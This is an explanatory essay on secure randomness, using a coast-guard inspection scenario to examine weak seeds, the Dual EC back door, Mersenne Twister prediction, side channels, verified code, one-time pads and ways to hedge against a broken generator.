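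One can even build a generator directly on unstructured lattices. The seed is a list of secret numbers, and the generator multiplies them by public random numbers, adds up the results and outputs only the leading part of the remainder. With the toy secret of 3 and 5, the first sum leaves 13, in the upper half of the range from 0 to 16, so the output bit is 1. The second leaves 3, which gives a 0. Discarding the rest of each remainder replaces the random errors used in ML-KEM. Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen proved in 2012 that, with a large enough modulus, anyone who can tell such output from random bits can also solve equations with errors.

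With a list of a thousand secret numbers, each output takes only a thousand multiplications. I think this is a better choice than Blum-Blum-Shub for a designer who insists on a security proof, because Shor's algorithm doesn't threaten it and it lacks the kind of symmetry that some attacks exploit. It still has more algebraic structure than AES, and far fewer people have tried to break it at any particular size.

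## Weak seeds, leaks and faulty generators

A smuggler who can guess the seed can work out the port authority's schedule, even if the cipher is perfect. Many generators have failed in practice because the seed had too few possible values, a programmer made a mistake, or the designers chose constants that could hide a shortcut. None of these failures required anyone to invert a one-way function or find a pattern in AES.

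By definition, the superintelligent cryptanalyst is not given the seed. But it may still guess the seed if it was badly chosen, or work it out from how long a computer takes to respond.

### From physical noise to a warehouse number

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe how a computer normally gets its random numbers. It collects a little physical randomness, cleans out the biases, and stretches the rest with a pseudorandom generator. Each stage can fail:

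| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The computer measures unpredictable events, such as the exact times of keystrokes | A new router has no keyboard or disk, and its clock may start at zero |
| Pool | Software mixes the measurements together and extracts a seed | A programming error leaves the measurements out |
| Generator | An algorithm stretches the seed | The algorithm is unsuitable, or its designer knows a shortcut |
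| Use | A program turns the bits into a key, a shuffled deck or a warehouse number | The program introduces a bias or leaks the seed |

Removing a bias can be simple. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, we can toss it in pairs, write 0 for heads then tails and 1 for tails then heads, and ignore the other results. Each of the two orders has a probability of 24 per cent, so the bits are fair, though this discards about half the tosses.

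A long seed can still be easy to guess. Cryptographers say that a seed has k bits of entropy if an attacker's best single guess is right with probability 1/2^k. Hashing the time of day in milliseconds with SHA-256 gives a 256-bit string, but a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds, so the string has at most about 26 bits of entropy.

### Seeds with too few values

In 1999 the gambling site PlanetPoker published its shuffling procedure to show that its games were fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999) used it to work out how to see every player's cards. A deck of 52 cards can be in about 2^226 orders, but the program started each shuffle from a 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 4.3 billion of them. It took the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left only 86.4 million possible seeds. By matching their own clock to the server's, the researchers cut the number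 of possible seeds to about 200,000.

A player in this game sees two private cards and then three shared ones. Five cards can be dealt in about 312 million orders, so the chance that any of 200,000 wrong shuffles would match all five by chance is about one in 1,560. The researchers' program tried the shuffles until one matched, then displayed the other players' hands and the cards still to come. Generating the shuffles with AES would not have protected the site, because the researchers could have run AES on the same 200,000 seeds.

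A fault in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, did more damage. In 2006 its developers changed OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, to stop a testing tool's warnings about how it used memory. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009) that the change also stopped OpenSSL from mixing noise into its pool. It still mixed in the length of each block of noise, which an attacker could predict, and the process ID, one of 32,768 numbers that the operating system assigns to running programs. Allowing for different kinds of machine and setup, OpenSSL could produce only 294,912 RSA keys of any given length. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days and then look up the private key of anyone whose key came from the faulty version.

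The faulty version appeared on 17 September 2006, and Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, warned that the flaw also affected some keys made properly elsewhere. Each DSA signature needs a fresh secret random number, and anyone who can guess it can calculate the signer's private key. Debian therefore told users to treat as compromised every DSA key ever used to sign anything on an affected machine.

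Small devices can run out of noise even when the code contains no such mistake. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) collected public keys from across the internet and calculated the private keys of 0.50 per cent of the hosts offering encrypted web connections and 1.06 per cent of those offering SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. Nearly all the vulnerable devices they investigated were routers, firewalls and similar equipment.

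Most of the broken web keys were RSA keys that shared one prime with another key. For example, the moduli 253 and 319 are 11 × 23 and 11 × 29. Real moduli are much larger and hard to factor, but finding a factor that two of them share takes only repeated subtraction and division. In the example, 319 − 253 is 66, dividing 253 by 66 leaves 55, and 66 − 55 is 11, which divides both moduli. The researchers compared 11 million moduli this way in under two hours.

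Devices that started in the same state should have produced identical keys, but these shared only one prime. This happened because OpenSSL mixed the current time, in seconds, into its entropy pool while it searched for primes. Two routers could find the same first prime but different second primes if their clocks advanced at different points in the second search.

Heninger and colleagues also started a Linux computer 1,000 times with the noise sources that a small device might lack switched off. Each time, they read 256 bits at the moment when the SSH program would normally start. They got only 27 different values, and the most common one came up 23.7 per cent of the time. The three cases compare as follows:

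| System | Apparent size | Possibilities to try | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online poker | 32-bit seed | about 200,000 | about 18 bits |
| Debian's OpenSSL | RSA key, often 1,024 bits | 294,912 | at most 18 bits |
| Linux at start-up, in the experiment | 256-bit value | 27 seen in 1,000 starts | about 2 bits |

An ordinary computer can search any of these, so a superintelligence would have no advantage here except in noticing the flaw.

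*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger) reports that a Linux update fixed the start-up problem. But *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* still found weak keys in one of every 172 certificates examined, at least 435,000 in all. *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025) checked about 11.5 million RSA keys and found none that shared a large prime, apart from the old Debian keys. This looks like progress, but many of the keys came from public certificate logs, and companies that issue logged certificates have reason to check the keys first. Weak keys could be more common in routers that sign their own certificates.

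### What testing can and cannot catch

Statistical tests find only crude failures. In *DROIDCCT*, Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 trillion results of cryptographic operations on about 600 million Android devices. They sorted the secret numbers used in signatures into 48,004 groups, each from one type of device and setup, and 30 groups failed the tests. In one MediaTek chip, some byte values came up too often, and the bias was clear after about 12 kilobytes. They also found 94 weak keys among 505 million RSA keys. Google traced the weak keys to a fault it had already fixed.

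A generator with a Debian-style fault would pass these tests if they used a long output from a single seed. The output of AES in counter mode looks random even when the key is all zeros, and anyone can calculate that output. No test of the output can show that the seed was hard to guess, so the authority has to know where the seed came from.

Dice are a good source of entropy. A fair six-sided die gives about 2.58 bits per roll, so 100 rolls are enough for a 256-bit seed. If the die is loaded so that one face comes up a fifth of the time, the authority needs 111 rolls. It can then hash the list of rolls to get the seed.

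### A generator that was never meant for secrets

A truly random seed doesn't help if the generator exposes its state. The Mersenne Twister, published by Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura in 1998, is the usual generator for simulations and the default in Python's random module. It repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 outputs and does well on most statistical tests, but its designers did not intend it for cryptography.

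The Mersenne Twister's state is a list of 624 numbers of 32 bits each. It produces each output by scrambling one number from the list in four steps, each of which combines the number with a shifted copy of itself by exclusive-or. Anyone can undo these steps. With four bits, for example, shifting 1011 one place to the right gives 0101, and combining the two gives 1110. The shift leaves the first bit unchanged, so the original began with 1. The second bit of the result is the exclusive-or of the first two original bits, so the second original bit was 0. The other two bits can be recovered the same way. An attacker who sees 624 consecutive outputs can therefore recover the whole list and calculate every later output.

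The smuggler sees only four bits a day, so it would take nearly 14 years to collect the about 19,937 bits needed to find the Mersenne Twister's starting state. A computer could then find the state by routine algebra, because each observed bit is the exclusive-or of certain bits of that state. But many programs start the generator from a 32-bit seed. The smuggler could try all 4.3 billion seeds in a few hours, and two weeks of inspections would almost certainly be enough to identify the right one.

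### The back door in Dual EC

Dual EC was a pseudorandom generator in a 2006 American government standard. Its two public constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. A toy version can use powers of ordinary numbers instead, keeping only the remainders after division by 23.

Suppose a generator works modulo 23, with Q = 5, P = 17 and a secret state of 3. Each output is Q raised to the current state, so the first is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The next state is P raised to the current state, and 17³ leaves 14. The second output is therefore 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

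Whoever chose the constants may know that 17 is the remainder of 5^7, and can then raise the first output, 10, to the seventh power to get 14, the generator's secret state. This always works because raising Q to the power of the state, and the result to the seventh power, is the same as raising P to the power of the state. Anyone else must find the 7 by solving a discrete logarithm problem, which is hard with numbers as large as those used in practice.

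The full-size generator drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, so the holder of the secret number has to try about 65,000 possibilities. If the authority used all the remaining bits in order, the smuggler could collect one full output in 60 days and identify the right state about ten days later.

Outsiders have never seen the secret number, so they cannot prove that anyone kept it, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. The NSA had blocked a way of generating Q that would have made a back door much harder to hide.

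Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, but NIST kept Dual EC in the standard. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the weakness was deliberate. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE library.

The standard allowed other constants, but Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) notes that the standard advised against them and barred products that used them from official certification. In November 2014, NIST published a revision that dropped Dual EC and kept only generators built from hash functions and block ciphers.

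Other people can also use a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software, which used Dual EC with a different Q from the standard one. The intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with their own. A cryptanalyst that could solve elliptic-curve discrete logarithms could calculate the secret number for the standard constants once, without tampering with anything, and use it against everyone who relied on those constants.

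Supporters of Dual EC had argued that its slowness was justified because a generator based on number theory gave more assurance. Even a valid security proof for randomly chosen constants would have given no protection against someone who chose the constants to create a backdoor.

Accidental flaws can look much like deliberate ones. *Factoring RSA Keys with Many Zeros* (Schneier, 2026) discusses RSA keys that contain regularly spaced blocks of zeros. Researchers found these keys in old certificates from companies including Yahoo and Verizon and on servers running CompleteFTP, and concluded that separate programs had failed in similar ways. Schneier speculates that a government agency might have arranged the failures, but offers no evidence beyond the pattern, which ordinary programming errors could also produce.

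### Leaks from the machine

A computer's running time or power use can reveal a secret. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, its running time depends on the key. One measurement may show very little, but an attacker can average many. A difference of one nanosecond, hidden in random delays of about a microsecond, starts to show after roughly a million measurements.

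A partial leak may be enough to find the seed. If an attacker learns 100 bits of a 128-bit seed, only 268 million possibilities remain. A superintelligent cryptanalyst could probably learn more from the same measurements than a human expert, but it could not recover information they don't contain. The authority's generator runs so rarely that even a listener beside the machine would get very few measurements.

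Programmers can prevent most timing leaks by keeping secrets from affecting which instructions run or which memory the program reads. ChaCha20 makes this easy, since on ordinary processors its additions, rotations and exclusive-ors take the same time whatever the data. Leaks through power use are harder to prevent, and shielding or distance may help more than better code.

### What AI systems have found in cryptographic libraries

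AI systems are already finding many implementation errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries before it began analysing the algorithms themselves. Programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly, in ways that could let an attacker break the encryption.

OpenSSL has received similar reports from the security company AISLE, which uses AI to search code. In September 2025 OpenSSL's developers fixed a timing leak that AISLE had found in OpenSSL's code for a Chinese signature standard. In January 2026 they fixed twelve more vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found. Some had been in the code for more than twenty years, although OpenSSL is among the most closely examined programs. Most were in the parts that read incoming messages and files, so they would matter little to an authority whose computer never receives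 any.

### Would a superintelligence go round the mathematics?

Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, has said that cryptography is typically bypassed rather than penetrated. Many people expect a superintelligence to bypass it too. The evidence supports them for symmetric primitives, since the model that found exploitable errors in deployed libraries could attack only seven of AES's ten rounds.

But the historical record partly reflects what humans find easy. People have broken more implementations than ciphers because reading code for mistakes takes less talent than inventing a new attack on AES, and that difference in difficulty may be smaller for a superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that the undisclosed weaknesses they reported in December 2026, which AI systems found in some public-key schemes, lie in the underlying mathematics.

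An attacker that can do both will presumably choose whichever is easier against a particular target. The easiest way to attack a neglected router is almost certainly through a software flaw or a weak key, but a small, carefully built generator with no network connection might be easier to attack through the cipher or an employee.

### What verified code covers

The same AI tools can help the defender. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets a precise specification on every possible input. Testing can't cover every input to AES, which has 2^128 possible blocks for each key. Firefox already uses verified code from the HACL* library, and Chrome uses elliptic-curve arithmetic produced by a verified tool, Fiat-Crypto.

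In 2017 Katherine Ye and colleagues verified a complete hash-based generator, the version of HMAC-DRBG in the mbedTLS library. They proved that the program matches its specification and that the specified generator's output is pseudorandom. The second proof assumes that the underlying hash construction is secure and that the seed is truly random.

A proof about the code would have prevented some of the failures in this section, but not others:

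| Failure | Would verifying the code have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Poker seeds taken from the clock | No, if the specification called for the clock |
| Noise left out of Debian's pool | Yes, if the specification said to mix it in |
| Routers with no noise at start-up | No, because the code had nothing unpredictable to work with |
| Dual EC's constants | No, because a perfect implementation has the same back door |
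| Timing leaks | Often, if the proof also covers how the program handles secrets |

Errors can also occur in the unverified code around verified components. In 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a library with verified components, could produce different signature keys from the same seed on different machines. The mistake was in unverified code used in place of a processor instruction.

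Most software remains unverified because verification takes so much work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems wrote long computer-checked proofs in 2026, which suggests that the work required will fall sharply. The authority would still have to read the specification itself, since an AI system could write a valid proof of the wrong statement. A generator's specification might be only a few pages long.

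Verification works well against implementation errors for anyone who controls the whole machine, but much less well for the internet at large. Almost six months after Debian's announcement, 30 per cent of the vulnerable servers that Yilek and colleagues were tracking still had weak keys. In 2024, sixteen years after the fix, Lenski found 12 SSH servers, 14 web servers and 5 users of code-sharing sites with Debian's weak keys. A superintelligence looking for any victim would find many machines that nobody had updated.

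The port authority has only one machine to look after. It can run a few hundred lines of verified code on a computer with no network connection and roll dice for the seed, though the smuggler could still bribe whoever rolled them.

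## What a secret random choice protects if the generator may fail

Even if the code is flawless and honest staff roll the dice for the seed, the authority still depends on its generator. Suppose the authority now covers a whole coast and inspects one of 1,000 sites each day. The smuggler sends one load a day through one site and wants to know which site to avoid.

The authority could choose each day's site by rolling three ten-sided dice, which give a number from 000 to 999. No predictor, however intelligent, could then guess the right site more than once in 1,000 days on average.

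The authority catches only one load in 1,000 this way, so the protection must come from deterrence. Suppose a load earns the smuggler $1,000 and getting caught costs $2 million. The smuggler then loses about $1,000 per load on average and is better off staying home. But a smuggler who knows the day's pick goes elsewhere and earns $1,000 every day.

### The most a sound generator can add

If no efficient test can tell the generator's picks from dice rolls with an advantage above e, then no efficient predictor can guess the next site with a probability above 1/1,000 + e. As with single bits, checking the predictor's guess is itself a test, and if the picks came from dice, the guess would be right with a probability of 1/1,000.

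The same e applies to a whole year of guesses. With dice, a smuggler who guesses every day has a 30.6 per cent chance of being right at least once. With the generator, the chance is at most 30.6 per cent plus e, rather than plus 365 times e, because checking whether any guess was right is a single test of the year's output.

*Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), an American government standard, gives a target for e. For a generator with 256 bits of security and an attacker who can do 2^128 computations, its formula allows an advantage of about 2^-31, which would raise the smuggler's chance from 0.1 per cent to 0.10000005 per cent. The standard describes this as what designers expect, because nobody can prove it without a hardness assumption.

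### What a broken generator gives away

Now suppose the cryptanalyst has found a fast way to work back from the picks to a 128-bit seed. Each pick carries about ten bits of information, so the counting argument used for the sixteen warehouses gives the following:

| Picks seen | Wrong seeds expected to fit |
|---|---|
| 12 | 340 |
| 13 | 0.34 |
| 14 | 0.00034 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 |

After about two weeks the smuggler knows every later pick. A 256-bit seed would last about four weeks.

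The break is useless to a smuggler who has seen no picks, because there is nothing to work back from. Most smugglers would be somewhere in between, with friends at a few sites who report whether the inspectors came. A report that they didn't come still rules out some seeds, but very few:

| Sites the smuggler can watch | Bits learned per day | Time to collect 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 31 years |
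| 10 | 0.11 | 3 years |
| 100 | 1.1 | 16 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 days |

The authority therefore gains something by keeping its inspection log private. But relying on this would be unwise, because fifteen dated entries from an old logbook, even nonconsecutive ones, would reveal the rest of the schedule.

### The price of too few random bits

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) analyzes how much a player can lose by having too few random bits in a simpler game. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average against any opponent. But if the game lasts 100 rounds and a player has only 60 random bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can gain at least 40 points on average, which means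 winning at least 70 rounds.

The opponent starts with all 2^60 ways the random bits could have come out and crosses out those that don't fit the player's moves, as the smuggler did with the toy generator's seeds. Every round, the opponent bets on the move that most of the remaining cases lead to. If the cases split evenly, the bet is no better than a guess, but the player's move rules out half of them and so reveals one bit. If nearly all the cases agree, the opponent learns little but almost always wins the point. Budinich and Fortnow prove that points won and bits learned together average at least one per round. Over 100 rounds the total therefore averages at least 100, and since the player has only 60 bits to reveal, at least 40 of that total must be points.

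The authority has a much greater shortage of random bits than this player. Its picks for a year would use about 3,650 bits, but a typical seed has only 128 or 256.

Ruling out 2^60 cases takes too long for an ordinary opponent. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players have limited computing power, a short seed is enough to come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium exactly when one-way functions exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that short seeds also fail without one-way functions in a wide class of repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss. An efficient opponent can then learn the seed after a number of rounds roughly proportional to its length and play the best response.

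They can prove only a small profit, because they count only the profit from the round in which the opponent first uses what it has learned. Their paper left open whether an efficient opponent could always keep a steady profit per round. There is no such doubt in the authority's case, because an opponent who learns the seed can compute all the remaining picks.

### Whether to randomize at all

So far the authority has assumed that a random choice is best. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that it usually isn't. His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. Trying combinations at random is better than entering 0-0-0-0 over and over, but trying them in order is better still, because a random guesser wastes time on repeats. Yudkowsky's general claim is that randomness improves a method only where the method was doing something stupid, and that anyone who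 can see the stupidity can usually remove it without randomness.

If contraband simply washed ashore, this would be good advice. The authority should work out where the currents carry most of it and go there. Choosing a place by rolling dice would ignore that knowledge.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, makes an exception for opponents who can exploit a pattern. He considers rock-paper-scissors against a smarter player who knows how you choose your moves. Any method that player can predict will lose, whereas random play wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, and can't do better than that. Likewise, the dice on the coast guarantee that the authority catches one load in 1,000, and it needs more inspectors to catch more.

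In a thought experiment from the same essay, someone copies a string of quantum random bits and gives the copy to the opponent. The bits are as random as before but no longer help, so the protection comes entirely from the opponent's ignorance of them. A generator's output therefore protects as well as dice until the smuggler can calculate it, after which it protects no better than a published timetable.

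The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, commenting on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, agreed that if you know how likely each situation is, some fixed strategy does at least as well as any random one. But he replied that often you don't know, and then randomness can provably help. To adapt his example to the coast, suppose a gang stores goods at 250 of the 1,000 sites, all in the northern half or all in the southern half, and the inspectors want to find out which. If they visit sites in a fixed order, the gang may place the goods so that the inspectors need 251 visits to be sure. If they choose sites at random, each visit has a one-in-four chance of finding goods, so they need four visits on average, wherever the goods are.

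Yudkowsky answered that planning for the worst case amounts to assuming the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in your mind except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description, but said computer scientists plan this way because they don't know what inputs to expect, not because they believe such an enemy exists. Their argument is about problems without an opponent, but the authority has one. *The Power of Noise* (2014), which supports Aaronson's position, notes that the opponent doesn't have to be superintelligent, since randomizing is worthwhile against anyone better than you at rock-paper-scissors.

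Predictable numbers can also do harm in programs that handle no secrets. Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, repeatedly picks one item and divides the rest into smaller and larger ones. With random picks, sorting a million items takes about 28 million comparisons. But someone who can predict the picks can arrange the list so that each pick splits it as unevenly as possible, which raises the number to about 500 billion. *On Trivial Predictability*, from the website of the PCG family of fast generators, warns that attackers use such inputs to overload public websites.

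### Doing without the generator

The authority can avoid all these risks by rolling its three dice every morning. A year of picks takes only about 3,650 random bits, or 456 bytes, so there is no good reason to rely on a hardness assumption for a decision of this size.

If the random bits come from a hardware device instead of dice, ten of them give a number from 0 to 1,023. The authority should throw away anything above 999 and draw again, because taking the remainder on division by 1,000 would make the first 24 sites twice as likely as the others. The extra draws raise the yearly total to about 3,740 bits, still under 500 bytes.

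Rolling each day is also safer than preparing a year's list, because a thief can copy a list as easily as a seed.

### Sending a pick in perfect secrecy

Suppose the inspectors are based in another town and the smuggler can hear their radio. Today's pick is site 417. Head office and the inspectors share a secret list of random numbers from 0 to 999, and today's number is 902. Head office adds 902 to 417 to get 1,319, drops the thousands digit and broadcasts 319. The inspectors subtract 902, add 1,000 because the result is negative, and get 417.

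The smuggler hears 319 but learns nothing about the site, because for every site exactly one secret number would have produced 319, and all the secret numbers are equally likely. This method is called the one-time pad. According to the textbook *Cryptography*, Gilbert Vernam described it in 1917 for telegraph messages, and people long thought it unbreakable, but there was no proof until Shannon's work more than 30 years later.

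The example also shows why Shannon's rule about key length holds. If there were only 500 possible secret numbers, at most 500 sites could have produced 319, and the smuggler could rule out the rest. So the secret list for a year of picks takes about 3,650 bits, and somebody has to carry it to the inspectors in advance.

Each number is safe for only one message. If head office uses 902 again the next day to send 186, it broadcasts 88. By then the smuggler has seen the inspectors at site 417 and can subtract 417 from the earlier 319 to recover the key and decode the 88.

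The pad also doesn't prevent forgery. A smuggler who replaces the broadcast 319 with 320 sends the inspectors to site 418, even without knowing where they will go. The two offices need a separate secret to check that messages are genuine.

### Fewer random bits against a smuggler who sees little

The authority can manage with fewer random bits if it knows that the smuggler will learn only a few past picks. In the simplest version, it chooses two secret numbers from 0 to 1,008, say 648 and 778. On day t it calculates 648 + 778 × t and keeps the remainder on division by 1,009. (The method needs a prime number, and 1,009 is the first one above 1,000. On the rare days when the result is 1,000 or more, the inspectors stay in the office.)

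The first three picks are 417, 186 and 964. Someone who knows only one of them has learned nothing about any other, however much computing power they have, because every possible value for another day fits exactly one pair of secret numbers. But someone who knows the first two can see that the picks go down by 231 each day, and can work out the third by subtracting 231 from 186 to get −45, then adding 1,009 to get 964.

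Mathematicians call such picks pairwise independent. Adding a secret multiple of t², another of t³ and so on gives k-wise independent picks, which means that any k of them behave exactly like k separate rolls of the dice. If the authority is sure that nobody can buy more than 30 of its inspection reports in a year, 31 secret numbers are enough, or about 310 bits. Against a smuggler who sees every inspection, the authority would need 365 numbers, as many as it would need with dice. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of complete picks, so it doesn't apply to a smuggler who watches one site every day and learns a little about every pick.

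Some uses of randomness require only that the picks be pairwise independent. For example, if the authority opens a sample of containers to estimate how many hold contraband, the expected squared error depends only on the joint probabilities for each pair of picks. Generating the picks from two secret random numbers then gives the same expected squared error as using thousands of dice rolls. No advance in cryptanalysis can change that, as long as nobody learns the sample early enough to move the goods.

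### Cleaning up an uneven source

Real dice and hardware devices are slightly biased, and tossing a biased coin in pairs gives fair bits only if every toss has the same bias and doesn't depend on the others. An extractor is a procedure that turns the output of a much messier source into almost perfectly random bits.

No fixed rule can extract a random bit from every high-entropy source. Any rule that turns 1,000 raw bits into one output bit must give the same output for at least half of the 2^1000 possible inputs. A source that produced only those inputs, all equally often, would have at least 999 bits of entropy, yet the output would never change.

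Extractors avoid this problem by using a second random string to choose the rule. The string can be public, and the authority can reuse it for years, as long as the source doesn't depend on it. The leftover hash lemma shows that if the raw data contain about 128 bits more entropy than the authority wants to extract, the output differs from perfect randomness by less than 2^-64.

Barker and colleagues mention the case of a device with at least five bits of entropy in every eight it produces. For a year of picks, the authority would need about 756 bytes from such a device and a public string of about 1,200 bytes. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power could then predict a pick with a probability of at most 1/1,000 + 2^-64. This still assumes that the device produces the entropy its makers measured, but that depends on physics, and a better codebreaking algorithm wouldn't change it.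 Engineers often hash the raw data with SHA-256 instead. They then need no public string, but they have to assume that the hash function turns the raw data into nearly uniform random bits.

### Hedges for those who need more bits

A company that encrypts video calls for millions of customers can't deliver a one-time pad to each of them, so it has to use a generator. A 256-bit seed protects the calls against a faster search for the seed, but not against a flaw in the generator's algorithm.

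Frequent reseeding, which mixes fresh randomness into the generator, is mainly a remedy for leaks. Someone who has copied the generator's internal state loses track of it after a reseed that adds enough randomness at once. Suppose the authority mixes in a single coin toss each morning. A smuggler who knows the old state has only two possible picks to consider, and that day's inspection normally shows which was right. If the authority instead saves up 256 tosses and mixes them in together, the old state no longer helps, and the smuggler has to find the new one from scratch.

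Reseeding helps less against someone who can break the algorithm itself. With a new 128-bit seed every month, the smuggler can watch for two weeks and then smuggle safely for two. With a new seed every ten days, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the smuggler. Before the tenth pick the smuggler has seen nine, which leave about 340 billion possible seeds, and any reasonable generator would spread their tenth picks almost evenly over the 1,000 sites. But this uses about 4,700 random bits a year, more than it would take to pick the sites directly from random bits.

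A better hedge is to combine independent sources. In the standard by Barker and colleagues, the only constructions that offer fully random output also keep a generator running. One of them combines fresh bits from a physical source with the generator's output by exclusive-or. The authority can do the same by adding its dice roll to the generator's number and dropping the thousands digit, so that 530 and 964 give 494. The dice then make every site equally likely even if the cryptanalyst breaks the generator, and the smuggler still has to break the generator if an employee secretly films the dice.

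Combining two generators can protect against the failure of either one in the same way. Suppose someone could distinguish the exclusive-or of AES output and ChaCha20 output from random bits. They could use the same method against AES alone, by choosing a ChaCha20 seed and combining its output with the AES output, and likewise against ChaCha20 alone. An attack on the combination is therefore an attack on both, so the combination is secure if either generator is. The two seeds must be independent. In the extreme case, two copies of AES with the same seed would cancel out and leave only zeros.

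The weak point of this hedge is a discovery that breaks several generators together, as Shor's algorithm did to RSA and elliptic curves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a method that breaks every generator, and that otherwise each one has a separate 10 per cent chance of failing:

| Generators combined | Chance that the combination fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% |
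| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.0% |

On these figures, adding a second generator removes most of the risk, and adding a fourth removes almost none. Only true randomness would remove the last 2 per cent. It makes sense to choose generator designs that differ as much as possible, such as AES, ChaCha20 and a lattice-based generator.

### What the smuggler can see anyway

Keeping the random choice secret doesn't hide the list of sites it was made from. If the authority's list of 1,000 sites leaves out a few private jetties, the inspectors will never go there, and the smuggler can use them without predicting anything. A superintelligent planner would probably gain more from finding a landing place the authority forgot than from attacking AES.

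The probabilities are also hard to hide, because anyone who watches for long enough can estimate them. Suppose the authority spends 60 per cent of its inspections on the 50 busiest sites. Each of the other 950 then has about a 0.042 per cent chance of being inspected each day, less than half of what it was. With a profit of $1,000 a load and a penalty of $2 million, a load through a quiet site now earns about $157 on average, so smuggling has become profitable even though each pick is still unpredictable.

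Finally, the pick stops being secret when the inspectors act on it. If their van leaves at six in the morning and reaches the farthest site at ten, a smuggler who sees it take the coast road has up to four hours to send the load somewhere else. Preparations, such as booking a ferry to an island the evening before, can reveal the pick even earlier. Even if the authority waits to make the pick until the crew is in the van, the van's route can still reveal it.
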